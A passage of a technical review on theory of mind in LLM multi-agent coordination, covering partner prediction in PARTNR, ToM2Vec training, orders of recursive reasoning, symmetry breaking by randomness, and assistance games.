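Success fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. The one increase, 1.9 points, is smaller than its standard error. Some of the individual drops could also be chance, since there was only one run per setting. The 16 comparisons also aren't independent, because they reuse the same models and tasks. But every model's average drop was between 2.8 and 5.3 points, and a pattern this regular is unlikely to be chance. It also fits the results of Riedl's number-guessing game, where telling agents to consider the others didn't reliably help groups win.

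### Premature commitment

Suppose one plate is left on the dining table. The robot predicts that the human will carry it, so it declares itself finished. But the human is on the way to switch on a lamp and never comes back for the plate. Szlatincsán and colleagues call this premature commitment, which means acting on a guessed division of work instead of on what the robot sees its partner doing.

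Two of their findings support this explanation. First, wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons when agents had to predict. They seem to have left more to each other, and mostly weren't failing because they duplicated more work. Second, for DeepSeek, the harm shrank as the predictions improved. With no shared information, the robot named the right kind of action 28% of the time and success fell by 7.1 points. The figures were 37% and 6.6 points with object knowledge, 44% and 5.2 points with sight of the partner, and 49% and 2.4 points with both.

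Other findings fit less well. Gemini followed the same pattern only loosely, and the Llama models didn't follow it at all. Failed tasks were about half complete on average, with or without prediction. If the typical new failure were a single forgotten plate, they should have been closer to complete when agents predicted, at least in tasks with more than two or three parts. The robot's share of the sub-tasks also hardly changed, staying between 52% and 61% in all 32 runs.

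Prediction may also have left less room for the agent's own planning. An agent could write at most 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time it planned, and its reasoning about its partner counted toward that limit. The prompt was also longer. An extra experiment gives this explanation some support. The researchers told both Llamas where every object was at all times, so neither had to search. The robot controlled by the smaller Llama still took 1,054 simulator steps to pick up its first object when it had to predict, compared with 421 when it didn't.

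Crowding and premature commitment could both have contributed to the drop in success. A useful control would be an instruction of the same length to predict something irrelevant to the task. If success fell just as much, the guesses about the partner wouldn't be the cause.

The extra experiment also rules out missing knowledge of object locations as the only reason prediction hurts. With complete object knowledge, prediction still lowered success in all four comparisons, by 6.2 and 2.3 points for the smaller Llama and by 1.6 and 0.6 points for the larger one, although the larger model's losses are small enough to be chance. Most of the wasted effort also remained. The larger Llama's lowest figure for wasted effort was 31.5% with complete object knowledge, compared with 36.5% without it. Two agents who both know where everything is still reach for the same things, leaving plenty of wasted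 effort that good inference could reduce.

### Recognising an action or anticipating it

The agents in this experiment were not very good at predicting their partners' actions. Lenient scoring accepted either the partner's current action or its next one, while strict scoring accepted only the next. Strict scoring lowered accuracy on the kind of action by more than a third on average. The larger Llama was the best predictor under both methods, at about 56% with lenient scoring and 35% with strict. Even with complete knowledge of the objects, it never exceeded 46% under strict scoring. Seeing the partner also helped prediction much less when recognising an ongoing action didn't count.

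Agents found it even harder to name the object. When they could both see their partner and share object knowledge, their lenient accuracy on the kind of action rose by about 15 points, but their accuracy on the action's main object or place, measured only when they had the kind of action right, rose by just 1 to 4 points. This is a serious weakness for coordination, because an agent that knows only that its partner is about to pick something up can't tell which object to leave alone.

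A model could do well at the task and still predict its partner badly. DeepSeek had the highest success rate, but without shared information its robot was the worst predictor of all. Yet when the prompt required a prediction, DeepSeek mentioned its partner in nearly every piece of reasoning. Without that requirement, models that mentioned their partners more often also succeeded more often, but there were only four models, and the pattern could easily reflect general ability.

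None of the four was a frontier model, and the larger Llama ran in a compressed form. A stronger model might predict well enough for the instruction to help. There is no sign of this in the study, since DeepSeek had the largest average loss, but the range of models is too narrow to conclude much about the best ones.

### Training a model to match its partner's reasoning

Sivakumaran and colleagues take a different approach with ToM2Vec. They argue that text is a poor medium for a partner model because a sentence such as "my partner is fetching a dish" settles on one possibility. A language model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes before producing each word, might be able to represent several possibilities at once. ToM2Vec trains a model to produce vectors that stand for its partner's reasoning, in these steps:

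1. Two copies of the model Qwen3-8B play together. The partner writes out its reasoning about what to do next, which the main agent can't see.
2. The training program splits that reasoning into eight chunks of whole sentences. It takes the internal vector at the middle of each chunk, plus the vectors at the very start and end. These ten vectors are the target.
3. The main agent, working only from what it can observe, generates ten vectors of its own. It feeds each one back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word.
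4. Training adjusts the main agent so that its vectors point in the same directions as the partner's.

The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat{z}_k, z_k),$$

where $\hat{z}_k$ is the agent's $k$-th vector, $z_k$ is the partner's, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The score in the game plays no part. During an actual game the partner's reasoning isn't available, so the agent generates its ten vectors, then writes its own reasoning and chooses an action with the vectors in its context. This adds about a second to a decision that already takes eleven or twelve.

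The results below are averages over three Overcooked layouts, with 30 games each. The accuracy columns come from separate multiple-choice questions about the partner. The last column is the share of the possible gain captured, with the untrained model as the baseline.

| Agent | Names partner's sub-task | Names partner's next action | Score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.0% | 55.3% | 94.7 | 0% |
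| Prompted to consider its partner | 55.0% | 56.3% | 96.4 | 7% |
| Trained to write its partner's reasoning as text | 59.3% | 61.3% | 97.6 | 13% |
| Majority of three attempts | 54.7% | 57.7% | 98.7 | 17% |
| ToM2Vec | 62.3% | 64.0% | 106.7 | 52% |
| Oracle | – | – | 117.7 | 100% |

The prompted agent achieved $(96.4 - 94.7)/(117.7 - 94.7)$, or about 7%, of the oracle's gain, and it did worse than the untrained agent in the Cramped Room layout. An agent that adapts to how deeply its partner reasons scored slightly higher than the prompted agent, at 98.9. ToM2Vec gained 12 points, or 52% of the oracle's gain. That is modest in absolute terms, since a soup is worth 20 points and even the oracle added only a little more than one soup per game. But ToM2Vec's lead was statistically significant in 16 of 18 comparisons with other methods across the three layouts.

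The agent trained to write its partner's reasoning scored only about 3 points below ToM2Vec on the questions in the table, but it gained 2.9 points in the game, while ToM2Vec gained 12. Better predictions therefore can't fully explain ToM2Vec's larger gain. The vectors may hold useful information that multiple-choice questions miss, such as the second most likely thing the partner will do. Vectors may also be easier for the agent to act on than a written guess. Or practising another cook's reasoning may have made the model better at reasoning about kitchens in general, whoever the partner was.

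Several tests suggest that the vectors carry information about the partner. In one, the researchers measured how well the model predicted the partner's true reasoning when given vectors from the correct situation, from a different kitchen, or from a partner trying to sabotage the work. The correct vectors gave the best predictions 98.6% of the time. Another test resembles the corridor example with the tomato and the lettuce. The partner starts halfway between the onions and the dishes, and the researchers collected ten samples of reasoning, five from a partner heading for the onions and five from one heading for the dishes. As the partner stepped towards the dishes, the dish-bound reasoning became easier for the agent to predict and the onion-bound reasoning became harder. Bayes' rule would shift the probabilities in the same direction, although nobody gave the agent a list of goals in this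 test.

These tests show what the vectors contain, but not whether that content produces the higher score. A more direct check would be to run a game in which the agent receives vectors from an unrelated moment. If the score stayed at 106.7, the benefit would have to come from the training in general.

### Unfamiliar partners and other games

To check that ToM2Vec hadn't merely learned to predict a copy of itself, Sivakumaran and colleagues also paired it with other models over 20 games per layout. It still helped with both partners. With GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, the team's average score rose from 167 with the untrained agent to 185 with ToM2Vec, and with Gemma 4 it rose from 81 to 89. The choice of partner mattered much more than the method, since replacing an untrained Qwen partner with GPT-5.4 added about 72 points.

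In Hanabi, ToM2Vec raised the average score from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. Prompting raised it to 9.6, and the agent trained on text scored 10.6. ToM2Vec's lead is statistically significant over the untrained and prompted agents, but not over the agent trained on text. All of these scores are far below the roughly 24 that agents trained on Hanabi reach with their own partners.

The negotiation game mixes shared and private interests. Six parties with different priorities try to reach an agreement that at least five of them accept. ToM2Vec's negotiations succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the untrained model and 68% for the prompted one. The paper's main text describes this success rate as significantly higher than all the others, but the statistical tests in the appendix don't support this. The $p$-value is 0.078 for the difference from the untrained model and 0.607 for the difference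 from the prompted one. The gain may be real, but with only 100 negotiations it is far from established.

In the partly competitive game Decrypto, one player gives clues to a secret code, which both a teammate and an eavesdropping opponent try to decode. ToM2Vec won 14.8% of games as the teammate, up from 10.4%, and 93.5% as the eavesdropper, up from 87.4%. Over 1,000 games, both gains over the untrained model were significant, but ToM2Vec's leads over the agent trained on text were not. Inferring what someone means is evidently as useful for intercepting their messages as for helping them.

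Pairs of agents also played two chase games, in which they had to capture an opponent or escape from one. With ToM2Vec, they captured the opponent in all six games, up from four, and escaped in 11 of 12, up from nine. With prompting, they also captured the opponent in all six. These samples are too small to conclude much from.

### Several models, several recipes

The effect of a prompt may also depend on the model. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) tested five older models in a simulated city where three agents deliver food, medicine and security to districts whose health declines when supplies run low. Some agents had to write down what they expected the others to do. Some had to write down their own beliefs about the city, which a logic program checked for contradictions before the agents acted. Some did both,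 and some did neither.

GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed about as well. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only had to consider the other agents, and got worse when it also had to write down its own beliefs. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both additions. It is hard to conclude more than this. Kostka and Chudziak conclude that weaker models benefited most, but they also report in their analysis section that weaker models often made false predictions and coordinated worse as a result. They present the scores only as a chart and ran no significance tests. Their agents also announced their planned actions in a shared message area, so there was less unstated intent to infer than in PARTNR.

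### Answering questions about minds and acting on the answers

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) test whether agents that can say what a partner knows can also act on it. They use 300 household tasks in which agents have different private information, can't enter every room and can send only a few messages. For each task, they score functional theory of mind by whether the team completes the task, and literal theory of mind by whether an agent can answer a question at the end about what another agent knows, such as whether that agent thinks the fridge is open.

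A program wrote the tasks and discarded any that agents couldn't complete even when every agent had all the private information. Failures on the remaining tasks are therefore unlikely to come from trouble picking up bowls or opening cupboards.

On the hard half of the benchmark, the seven models averaged about 5% on completing tasks and 45% on answering questions correctly. None of them completed any task in all three attempts, but that is a stricter measure and isn't comparable with the average for questions.

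The gap mostly disappears on the standard half, where five of the seven models completed tasks at least as often as they answered questions correctly, and the overall averages were about 19% for both. Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of its tasks and answered 27.5% of its questions correctly. The difference between the halves probably comes largely from how Juneja and colleagues made them. Their program wrote new tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard half were tasks that leading models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard half. Selecting tasks that models fail, regardless of whether they can answer questions about them, tends to produce cases where models answer correctly more often than they complete the task. So the benchmark shows that a model can correctly answer questions about what its partner knows and still fail the task, but not how common this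 is.

The individual failures are more informative than the averages. The researchers read 40 of them and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room that the partner couldn't enter. Other agents opened a fridge as required but never told the teammate who needed to know. These agents often had the relevant fact but failed to turn it into a well-timed message or a sensible request, and ProAgent had the same trouble using what it knew.

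### Why the results differ

Telling an untrained model to think about its partner produced only 7% of the possible gain in ToM2Vec's Overcooked experiments and lowered success in PARTNR. The large improvement in ToM2Vec came from training, which PARTNR's agents didn't have, so the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to.

Wrong guesses are also harder to correct in PARTNR than in Overcooked. An Overcooked agent chooses one small move at a time, so it can correct a mistaken guess on the next turn. In PARTNR, a single action, such as searching a bedroom, lasts roughly 90 to 180 simulator steps on average, depending on the model. By the time the agent reconsiders, it may have spent a long time in the wrong room or declared itself finished. Predictions that are right half the time could therefore help in Overcooked but be worse than no prediction in PARTNR.

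The benefit also depends on what the agent has to infer. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) added a step in which the model interprets its partner's actions or position before choosing its own move. In Hanabi, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's average score from 10.3 to 13.3. In their version of the escape game, where one agent may need to lure the opponent away from the other, the success rate rose from 50% to 83%, though over very few games. In the capture game, where everybody's position is visible, the agents always succeeded with or without the step, but were a little quicker with it. Agashe and colleagues didn't try the step in Overcooked because they expected little benefit for the cost.

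Hanabi players give hints for their partners to interpret. An agent working with a silent robot in another room gets no such hints, so it can only guess the robot's next action. This would explain why prediction hurt DeepSeek most when it knew least about its partner. It doesn't explain why prompting helped Qwen3-8B much less in Hanabi than the extra step helped GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, may be better at reading hints, or it may have benefited from the additional thinking time.

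An oracle would help settle the question in PARTNR, as it did in Overcooked. Szlatincsán and colleagues point out that PARTNR teams can work more efficiently when a single planner controls both agents and so knows what each intends, but that setup requires no inference. A closer test would keep the agents separate and replace each guess with the partner's true next action. If success then rose above the level without prediction, the agents' main problem would be inaccurate guesses, and training like ToM2Vec's might fix it. If success still fell below that level, better guesses wouldn't be enough, because the agents would be failing even when they knew what their partner would do next.

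## How deep should agents reason about each other's reasoning?

When an agent predicts its partner, the partner may also be predicting the agent. If the partner is just doing its own work, the agent should step aside, but if the partner is about to step aside, the agent should keep going. Studies suggest that one level of reasoning about the partner often brings most of the benefit, and that a second level helps in some roles. When two agents face the same choice at the same moment, making different adjustments matters more than how deeply either one reasons.

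### Orders 0, 1 and 2

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define the orders for two agents, $i$ and $j$, that share a reward. Let $Q$ be the total reward the team can expect from the actions considered in state $s$, and let $\arg\max$ pick the action with the highest value. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_i^{(0)}(s) &= \arg\max_{a_i} Q(s, a_i),\\
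\pi_i^{(1)}(s) &= \arg\max_{a_i} Q\big(s, \pi_j^{(0)}(s), a_i\big),\\
\pi_i^{(2)}(s) &= \arg\max_{a_i} Q\big(s, \pi_j^{(1)}(s), a_i\big).
\end{aligned}$$

An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-$k$ agent chooses the best reply to its partner's order-$(k-1)$ policy, $\pi_j^{(k-1)}$, so an order-2 agent must also work out what its partner expects it to do. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2, partly because people rarely seem to go further.

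Every order of reasoning depends on an assumption about what an order-0 agent does. If that assumption is wrong for a particular partner, reasoning at a higher order will still depend on it.

### A game traced by hand

In Mu and colleagues' simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each gets 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. The task has the same structure as the salad kitchen with two knives. It is repeated for 15 rounds, so an agent can earn at most 75 points.

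Suppose both have just chosen A and failed, and each can see the other's last choice. An order-0 agent takes the partner's A as a fixed fact and switches to B. An order-1 agent expects the partner to switch in this way, so it stays on A. An order-2 agent expects the partner to stay on A, so it switches to B. With only two options, order 2 therefore behaves exactly like order 0, and the next round goes as follows:

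| | Partner of order 0 (switches) | Partner of order 1 (stays) | Partner of order 2 (switches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 0 (switches)** | both on B, fail | differ, succeed | both on B, fail |
| **Order 1 (stays)** | differ, succeed | both on A, fail | differ, succeed |
| **Order 2 (switches)** | both on B, fail | differ, succeed | both on B, fail |

Once one agent is on A and the other on B, the pair keeps succeeding, because an order-0 agent sees no reason to move and the higher orders correctly expect it to stay. Pairs that fail to split this way are stuck. Two order-1 agents remain on A for the whole game, each waiting for the other to switch, while two order-0 agents move together from A to B and back. The Qwen3 agents in Riedl's number-guessing game got caught in similar loops in their written reasoning.

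The successful pairs have orders that differ by exactly one. Mu and colleagues call such orders "aligned", so two agents of the same order count as misaligned.

### The same pairs in four tasks

Mu and colleagues tested these pairs with Llama 3.3 70B, running every setting 30 times. The agents played two versions of the matrix game. In one, each agent saw its partner's last choice, and in the other, it saw how often its partner had chosen each option so far. In the two navigation tasks, the agents cross a small grid to reach separate goals without colliding or swapping places. The second grid is so narrow that one agent has to move away from its goal to let the other pass. In the Overcooked task, the agents have to make one onion soup in a kitchen with symmetrically placed facilities.

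| | Orders one apart | Equal orders, or two apart |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, last choice visible | 75 points | 0 points |
| Matrix game, counts visible | 75 points | 0 to 22 points |
| First navigation task (limit 30 steps) | about 6 steps | 23 to 30 steps |
| Second navigation task (limit 30 steps) | 7 to 8 steps | about 30 steps |
| Overcooked (limit 100 steps) | 44 to 51 steps | 84 to 100 steps |

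Runs that failed count as having used all the steps, so a figure at the limit means that the pair practically never finished.

The scores of 75 and 0 in the first row follow from the definitions and show only that Llama carried out the reasoning reliably. The other rows are more informative. In the version with counts, agents that keep switching together eventually see both options equally often, have no reason to prefer either, and sometimes pick differently by chance. This is how some badly paired agents averaged up to 22. Two order-1 agents never switch, so they never reach such a tie and scored 0.

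Mu and colleagues conclude that reasoning about others helps only when the partners' orders of reasoning are compatible. This offers another explanation for failures that earlier researchers attributed to weak models or overthinking. It also predicts that giving every agent the same deeper reasoning can fail to improve the team's coordination.

### Estimating the partner's order

An agent doesn't know a new partner's order, so Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent estimates it from prediction errors. In each round, the agent predicts what a partner of order 0, 1 or 2 would do, adopts one of the three predictions, and chooses the best reply to it. After seeing what the partner did, it sets $\ell_k$ to 1 if the order-$k$ prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right.

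The researchers tried two ways of using these errors. Follow-the-Leader keeps a running total for each order and trusts the order with the fewest mistakes:

$$L_k \leftarrow L_k + \ell_k, \qquad \hat{k} = \arg\min_k L_k.$$

Hedge gives each order a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each mistake, and picks an order at random in proportion to the weights:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\, e^{-\eta \ell_k}, \qquad P(k) = \frac{w_k}{w_0 + w_1 + w_2}.$$

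With the learning rate $\eta$ set to 1, one wrong prediction cuts a weight to 37% of its previous value.

Both versions adapt quickly to a partner with a fixed order. In Overcooked, the adaptive agents finished in 44 to 58 steps with every such partner. In one recorded game, the cooks' actions don't interact for the first four steps, so the agent learns nothing about its partner's order. At the fifth step, both approach the pot. An order-0 partner walks into the agent's path, while an order-1 partner waits, and the agent updates its weights based on which it sees.

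Coordination is harder when both agents are adaptive, because each is trying to adjust to the other. In the matrix game with the last choice visible, two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0. Both start with no errors recorded. If ties go to the lowest order, as the scores suggest, each assumes that its partner is order 0 and will switch, so both stay and fail. Only the order-1 prediction, that the partner would stay, was correct. Both agents therefore follow it in the next round, expect the other to stay again, and switch. Order 1 is now wrong too, so the three error totals are level and the cycle repeats.

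Hedge escapes because it picks an order at random. In the opening round, two of the three orders predict a switch, so each agent stays with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. The chance that exactly one switches is $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$. Following these probabilities through all 15 rounds gives an expected score of about 68.6, and Mu and colleagues measured 68.2. Estimating the partner's order contributes nothing here, since neither agent has a fixed order to discover.

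### Tossing a coin instead

If random draws are enough, an agent might not need a partner model at all. Suppose each agent tosses a coin to choose A or B until the two choices differ, then repeats its last choice for the rest of the game. The probability that they still haven't differed after $t$ rounds is $1/2^t$, so the expected score is

$$5\sum_{t=1}^{15}\left(1-\frac{1}{2^t}\right) = 5\left(14+\frac{1}{2^{15}}\right) \approx 70.$$

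The pair loses one round on average and earns 70 of the 75 points. The same rule also earns 70 with a partner of order 0, 1 or 2, because a coin toss avoids the partner's choice half the time whatever the partner does, and all three orders stay put after a success. The table compares this calculation with Mu and colleagues' results for the version with the last choice visible:

| Partner | Follow-the-Leader | Hedge | Coin rule (calculated) |
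|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 | 73.1 | 70 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70.0 | 70 |
| Order 2 | 75 | 72.9 | 70 |
| A copy of itself | 0 | 68.2 | 70 |
| Average | 55 | 71 | 70 |

Estimating the partner's order therefore gains about one point over tossing a coin. Mu and colleagues didn't test a coin-tossing agent, so the large difference they found between well and badly matched pairs mostly measures how badly two predictable agents can do when they make the same adjustment.

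The set-up also makes this worse than it would usually be. Every matrix game starts just after a failure, because agents tend to keep coordinating once they have succeeded. If the starting choices had been random, half the badly matched pairs would have begun on different options and scored 75 without any reasoning. The symmetrical kitchen also removes differences in position that the cooks might otherwise use to decide who goes first.

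Mu and colleagues tested the limits of their finding by adding a third option, C, and raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes the model's answers more random. With the last choice visible, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66, and matched pairs between 47 and 74. An order-1 agent with an order-2 partner scored 47 or 61, depending on which was listed first, while order 0 with order 2, supposedly a bad match, scored 64 or 66. The researchers made both changes at once, so we can't tell which one weakened the effect. With three options, the coin rule becomes a three-way draw that fails one time in three and would earn 72.5. Only the pairs of order 0 and order 1 scored higher.

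Flipping a coin is a poor substitute for estimating the partner's order of reasoning when failure has serious consequences. Two drivers who relied on coin flips on a narrow road would collide once on average before they coordinated, and an agent in PARTNR may spend more than a hundred simulator steps on a bad choice. In a single-round game, the coin succeeds only half the time. Estimating the partner's order is more likely to be worth the effort in these cases, provided that the agent has already seen the partner act.

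The adaptive agent's advantage also shrinks when its partners are less artificial. In Overcooked, Mu and colleagues' adaptive agents took 48 to 49 steps on average across different kinds of partner, while fixed-order agents took 56 to 65. But an agent trained in a population by ordinary reinforcement learning also took 49 steps, without explicitly estimating anyone's order.

### What makes identical agents differ

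The coin works because it makes two identical agents do different things. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a proof that identical agents without randomness can't achieve the best result in a game like this one. Random bits solve the problem if the agents can broadcast them once, because the agents can then use any fixed rule for ordering the bits to determine who does what.

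An agent can recognise a coordination problem and still not solve it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a plan by the model Opus 4.5 for a game in which two players must choose the same one of five levers but see them numbered differently. The model correctly reasons that exactly one player must follow the other. It decides to start with lever 1, then follow if its partner's lever has a higher number than its own and stay otherwise.

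Suppose two copies adopt this plan and first choose different levers. Each starts on the lever it numbers 1, so each sees its partner on a higher number. Both follow, which makes them swap levers. Each now sees its partner on lever 1, a lower number, so both stay where they are permanently. The plan fails because it assumes that when one player sees a higher number, the other sees a lower one, which isn't true when each has its own numbering.

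In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models play single-round games with copies of themselves and told each model that its partner was the same model. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard game-theoretic baseline without communication. Knowing that the partner reasons the same way helped in games that reward matching choices. But in two-player games that reward different choices, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, which means they usually chose the same thing.

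GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two stronger models in the study, scored at least 0.86 in those games. Two copies with the same information and independent randomness couldn't reliably score that high, so the copies must have differed in some way. The researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and those labels could have been enough, but the researchers also write that the agents had no player number to break the tie.

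An openly assigned role is a more dependable solution. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of identical language-model agents that had to pick up objects without talking. Some objects required exactly one agent and others required all of them at once. Labels such as Leader and Follower did not help by themselves. At temperature 0, agents that needed to pick different objects completed no episodes with or without them, because nothing connected a label to a particular object.

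Telling the agents to predict one another helped them split up, but their predictions were right only about 30% of the time in that task. When everyone had to pick the same object, which agents could do without predicting, the predictions were right more than 90% of the time. Yuan and colleagues then told each agent to work out from the scene whether the team needed to split up or converge, and to do what its role implied. Overall success rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%, although both kinds of agent received the same information. In effect, the agents worked out a convention on the spot, whereas agents that train together learn one in advance.

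### When the partners already have different roles

Agents of equal order don't always fail to coordinate. Wang and colleagues' cooks were all order-1 agents, and they worked well with copies of themselves in kitchens where their positions and the state of the food gave them reasons to do different jobs. In the simulations in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (2020), planners that inferred other agents' goals helped more when their teammates also inferred goals.

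de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, studied a cooperative game with two distinct roles. A sender and a receiver each have a token on a board of nine tiles, and both tokens must end on particular tiles. Only the sender knows which. It moves first, and its route across the board is the only message the receiver gets. Afterwards both learn whether they succeeded, but the receiver never learns where it should have gone.

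Two order-0 agents can easily misunderstand each other. Suppose the sender moves right, up, left and left to indicate tile 3, and the receiver goes to tile 6. The sender concludes that this route sends the receiver to tile 6 and saves it for that tile, while the receiver concludes that the route means some tile other than 6. An order-1 receiver avoids this by considering what the sender has just learned, and goes to tile 6 the next time it sees the route.

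The table shows the average number of failed attempts before a pair succeeded with all 56 combinations of target tiles. The senders here preferred short routes.

| | Receiver of order 0 | Receiver of order 1 | Receiver of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender of order 0** | 771 | 49 | 290 |
| **Sender of order 1** | 221 | 139 | 108 |
| **Sender of order 2** | 258 | 52 | 144 |

Giving only the receiver one level of reasoning removes 94% of the failures. From there, more depth on either side increases failures. The results partly agree with Mu and colleagues, since the three best pairs have orders one apart. But an order-1 sender with an order-0 receiver, also one order apart, failed more often than two order-1 agents or two order-2 agents did.

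The results changed when senders also preferred routes that passed through the receiver's target. An order-2 sender then made no mistakes with a receiver of order 1 or order 2. It could work out how the receiver would read each route and choose one with a single plausible meaning. Two levels of reasoning helped here because the receiver could reason about the sender's known preference. De Weerd and colleagues' agents can also fall back to a lower order of reasoning when its predictions fit better, whereas Mu and colleagues' agents use a fixed order.

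### Depth in competition and negotiation

Partners want their orders to be one apart and don't care who is ahead, but in competitive games each agent wants to be the one ahead. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulated rock–paper–scissors, two five-action versions of it, and a bidding game. Order-1 and order-2 agents generally beat opponents one order below them. Order 3 added little, and order 4 helped only under special conditions.

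This happens because these agents estimate the opponent's order from prediction errors, as Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent does. When an order-3 agent starts to win, its order-2 opponent's predictions all fail, so the opponent loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like an order-0 agent. The order-3 agent then has to adjust to a new strategy, and the opponent soon recovers. Reasoning about others was also less useful in the five-action version, where every action loses to two others, because an agent that knows its opponent's expectation still can't tell which of two equally good replies the opponent will choose. Mu and colleagues' agents had the same difficulty with a third option.

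Negotiation mixes shared and opposing interests. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), two agents make competing offers to trade coloured chips with a third, who accepts the better offer or rejects both. Each agent needs certain colours to cross a board to its goal. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same for a thousand games, an order-0 agent could learn from experience which offers worked, and reasoning about the others added at most about 2 points. When all three changed every game, agents could not rely on past offers. Order-0 agents then gained nothing from negotiating, while an order-1 agent competing with an order-0 agent gained 22 points.

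First- and second-order reasoning increased the total gain that the three agents shared. Third-order reasoning brought extra points only to the agent using it, and fourth-order reasoning brought none. People also seem to adjust how deeply they reason. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017), in *Negotiating with other minds*, found that people used second-order reasoning when negotiating with a computer agent capable of it.

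An agent may not need to calculate nested beliefs to act as if it had them. *NestRL* (2026) first trains order-1 partners, which adapt to a set of fixed behaviours, then trains a robot with those partners. The robot learns order-2 behaviour without explicitly working out what its partner believes about it.

### Choosing teammates to fit

A manager could also choose which agents work together instead of changing how deeply each agent reasons about the others. In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) simulated a project manager and four engineers writing code together over five rounds. The manager, an order-1 or order-2 agent, predicted what each engineer would do. When matching was on, it worked with the engineers whose actions best fitted its predictions and changed the team if the fit became poor.

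Without matching, order-2 managers had lower final-round "cooperation" scores than order-1 managers on one set of programming problems, with all five language models. On the other set, order-2 managers scored higher with two models, the same with two and lower with one. Shao and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoners overthink. Mu and colleagues' account would also fit the results on the first set if the engineers behaved like order-0 agents, because order-1 managers would then match them better.

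However, Shao and colleagues measure cooperation as the share of engineers whose actions the manager predicted correctly, which is prediction accuracy rather than teamwork. Matching raises this share almost automatically, since the manager then works with the engineers it already predicts well. With matching, order-2 managers ended ahead on four of the five models and level on the fifth.

Shao and colleagues illustrate overthinking with a debate about the death penalty. The order-2 debater expects its teammates to develop its points about deterrence and discrimination, so it raises botched executions instead. The researchers call this worse cooperation, but leaving a topic to teammates and covering a new one is a reasonable way to divide the work.

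The share of code that passed its tests is better evidence of teamwork. On the first set of problems, it was 85.4% for the original system, 87.2% for an order-1 manager with matching, and 90.0% for an order-2 manager with matching. On the second set, the figures were 86.5%, 88.2% and 90.4%. With matching, the order-2 manager therefore did slightly better than the order-1 manager. No pass rates are given for managers that predicted their engineers but couldn't choose among them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over the original system came from the predictions and how much from picking the team.

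## How can an agent help someone whose goal it has not been told?

An assistant works for a person whose goal determines what counts as help, so it doesn't need a way to break ties, as two cooks who both want the same tomato do. But only the person knows the goal. An assistant that waits until it is certain will often act too late to be useful, and one that guesses wrong can leave the person worse off than if they had worked alone.

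### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the assistance game, the standard formal version of this problem. It presents the game as an improvement on a simpler method, in which a robot infers a person's reward function by watching them, then adopts it as its own. According to the paper, the simpler method has two flaws. A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but this method would make the robot want coffee itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching, which leaves no room for the person to teach the robot.

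An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot. It starts with a randomly chosen value $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. The person sees $\theta$, but the robot knows only how probable each value is. At every step, both players see the state $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Because this reward depends on the true $\theta$, the robot gains by learning about $\theta$ even though nobody instructs it to. It also has to learn while acting, because the person is already at work and gets no help while the robot only watches.

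The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach as well. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02 and making one of each earns 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

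More generally, two staples lead to a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). A person who ignored the robot would choose it only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

The robot needs to know which kind of person it is watching, because the same two items indicate "exactly 0.5" from one kind and "somewhere near 0.5" from the other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, in which what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what the person would have done with other goals.

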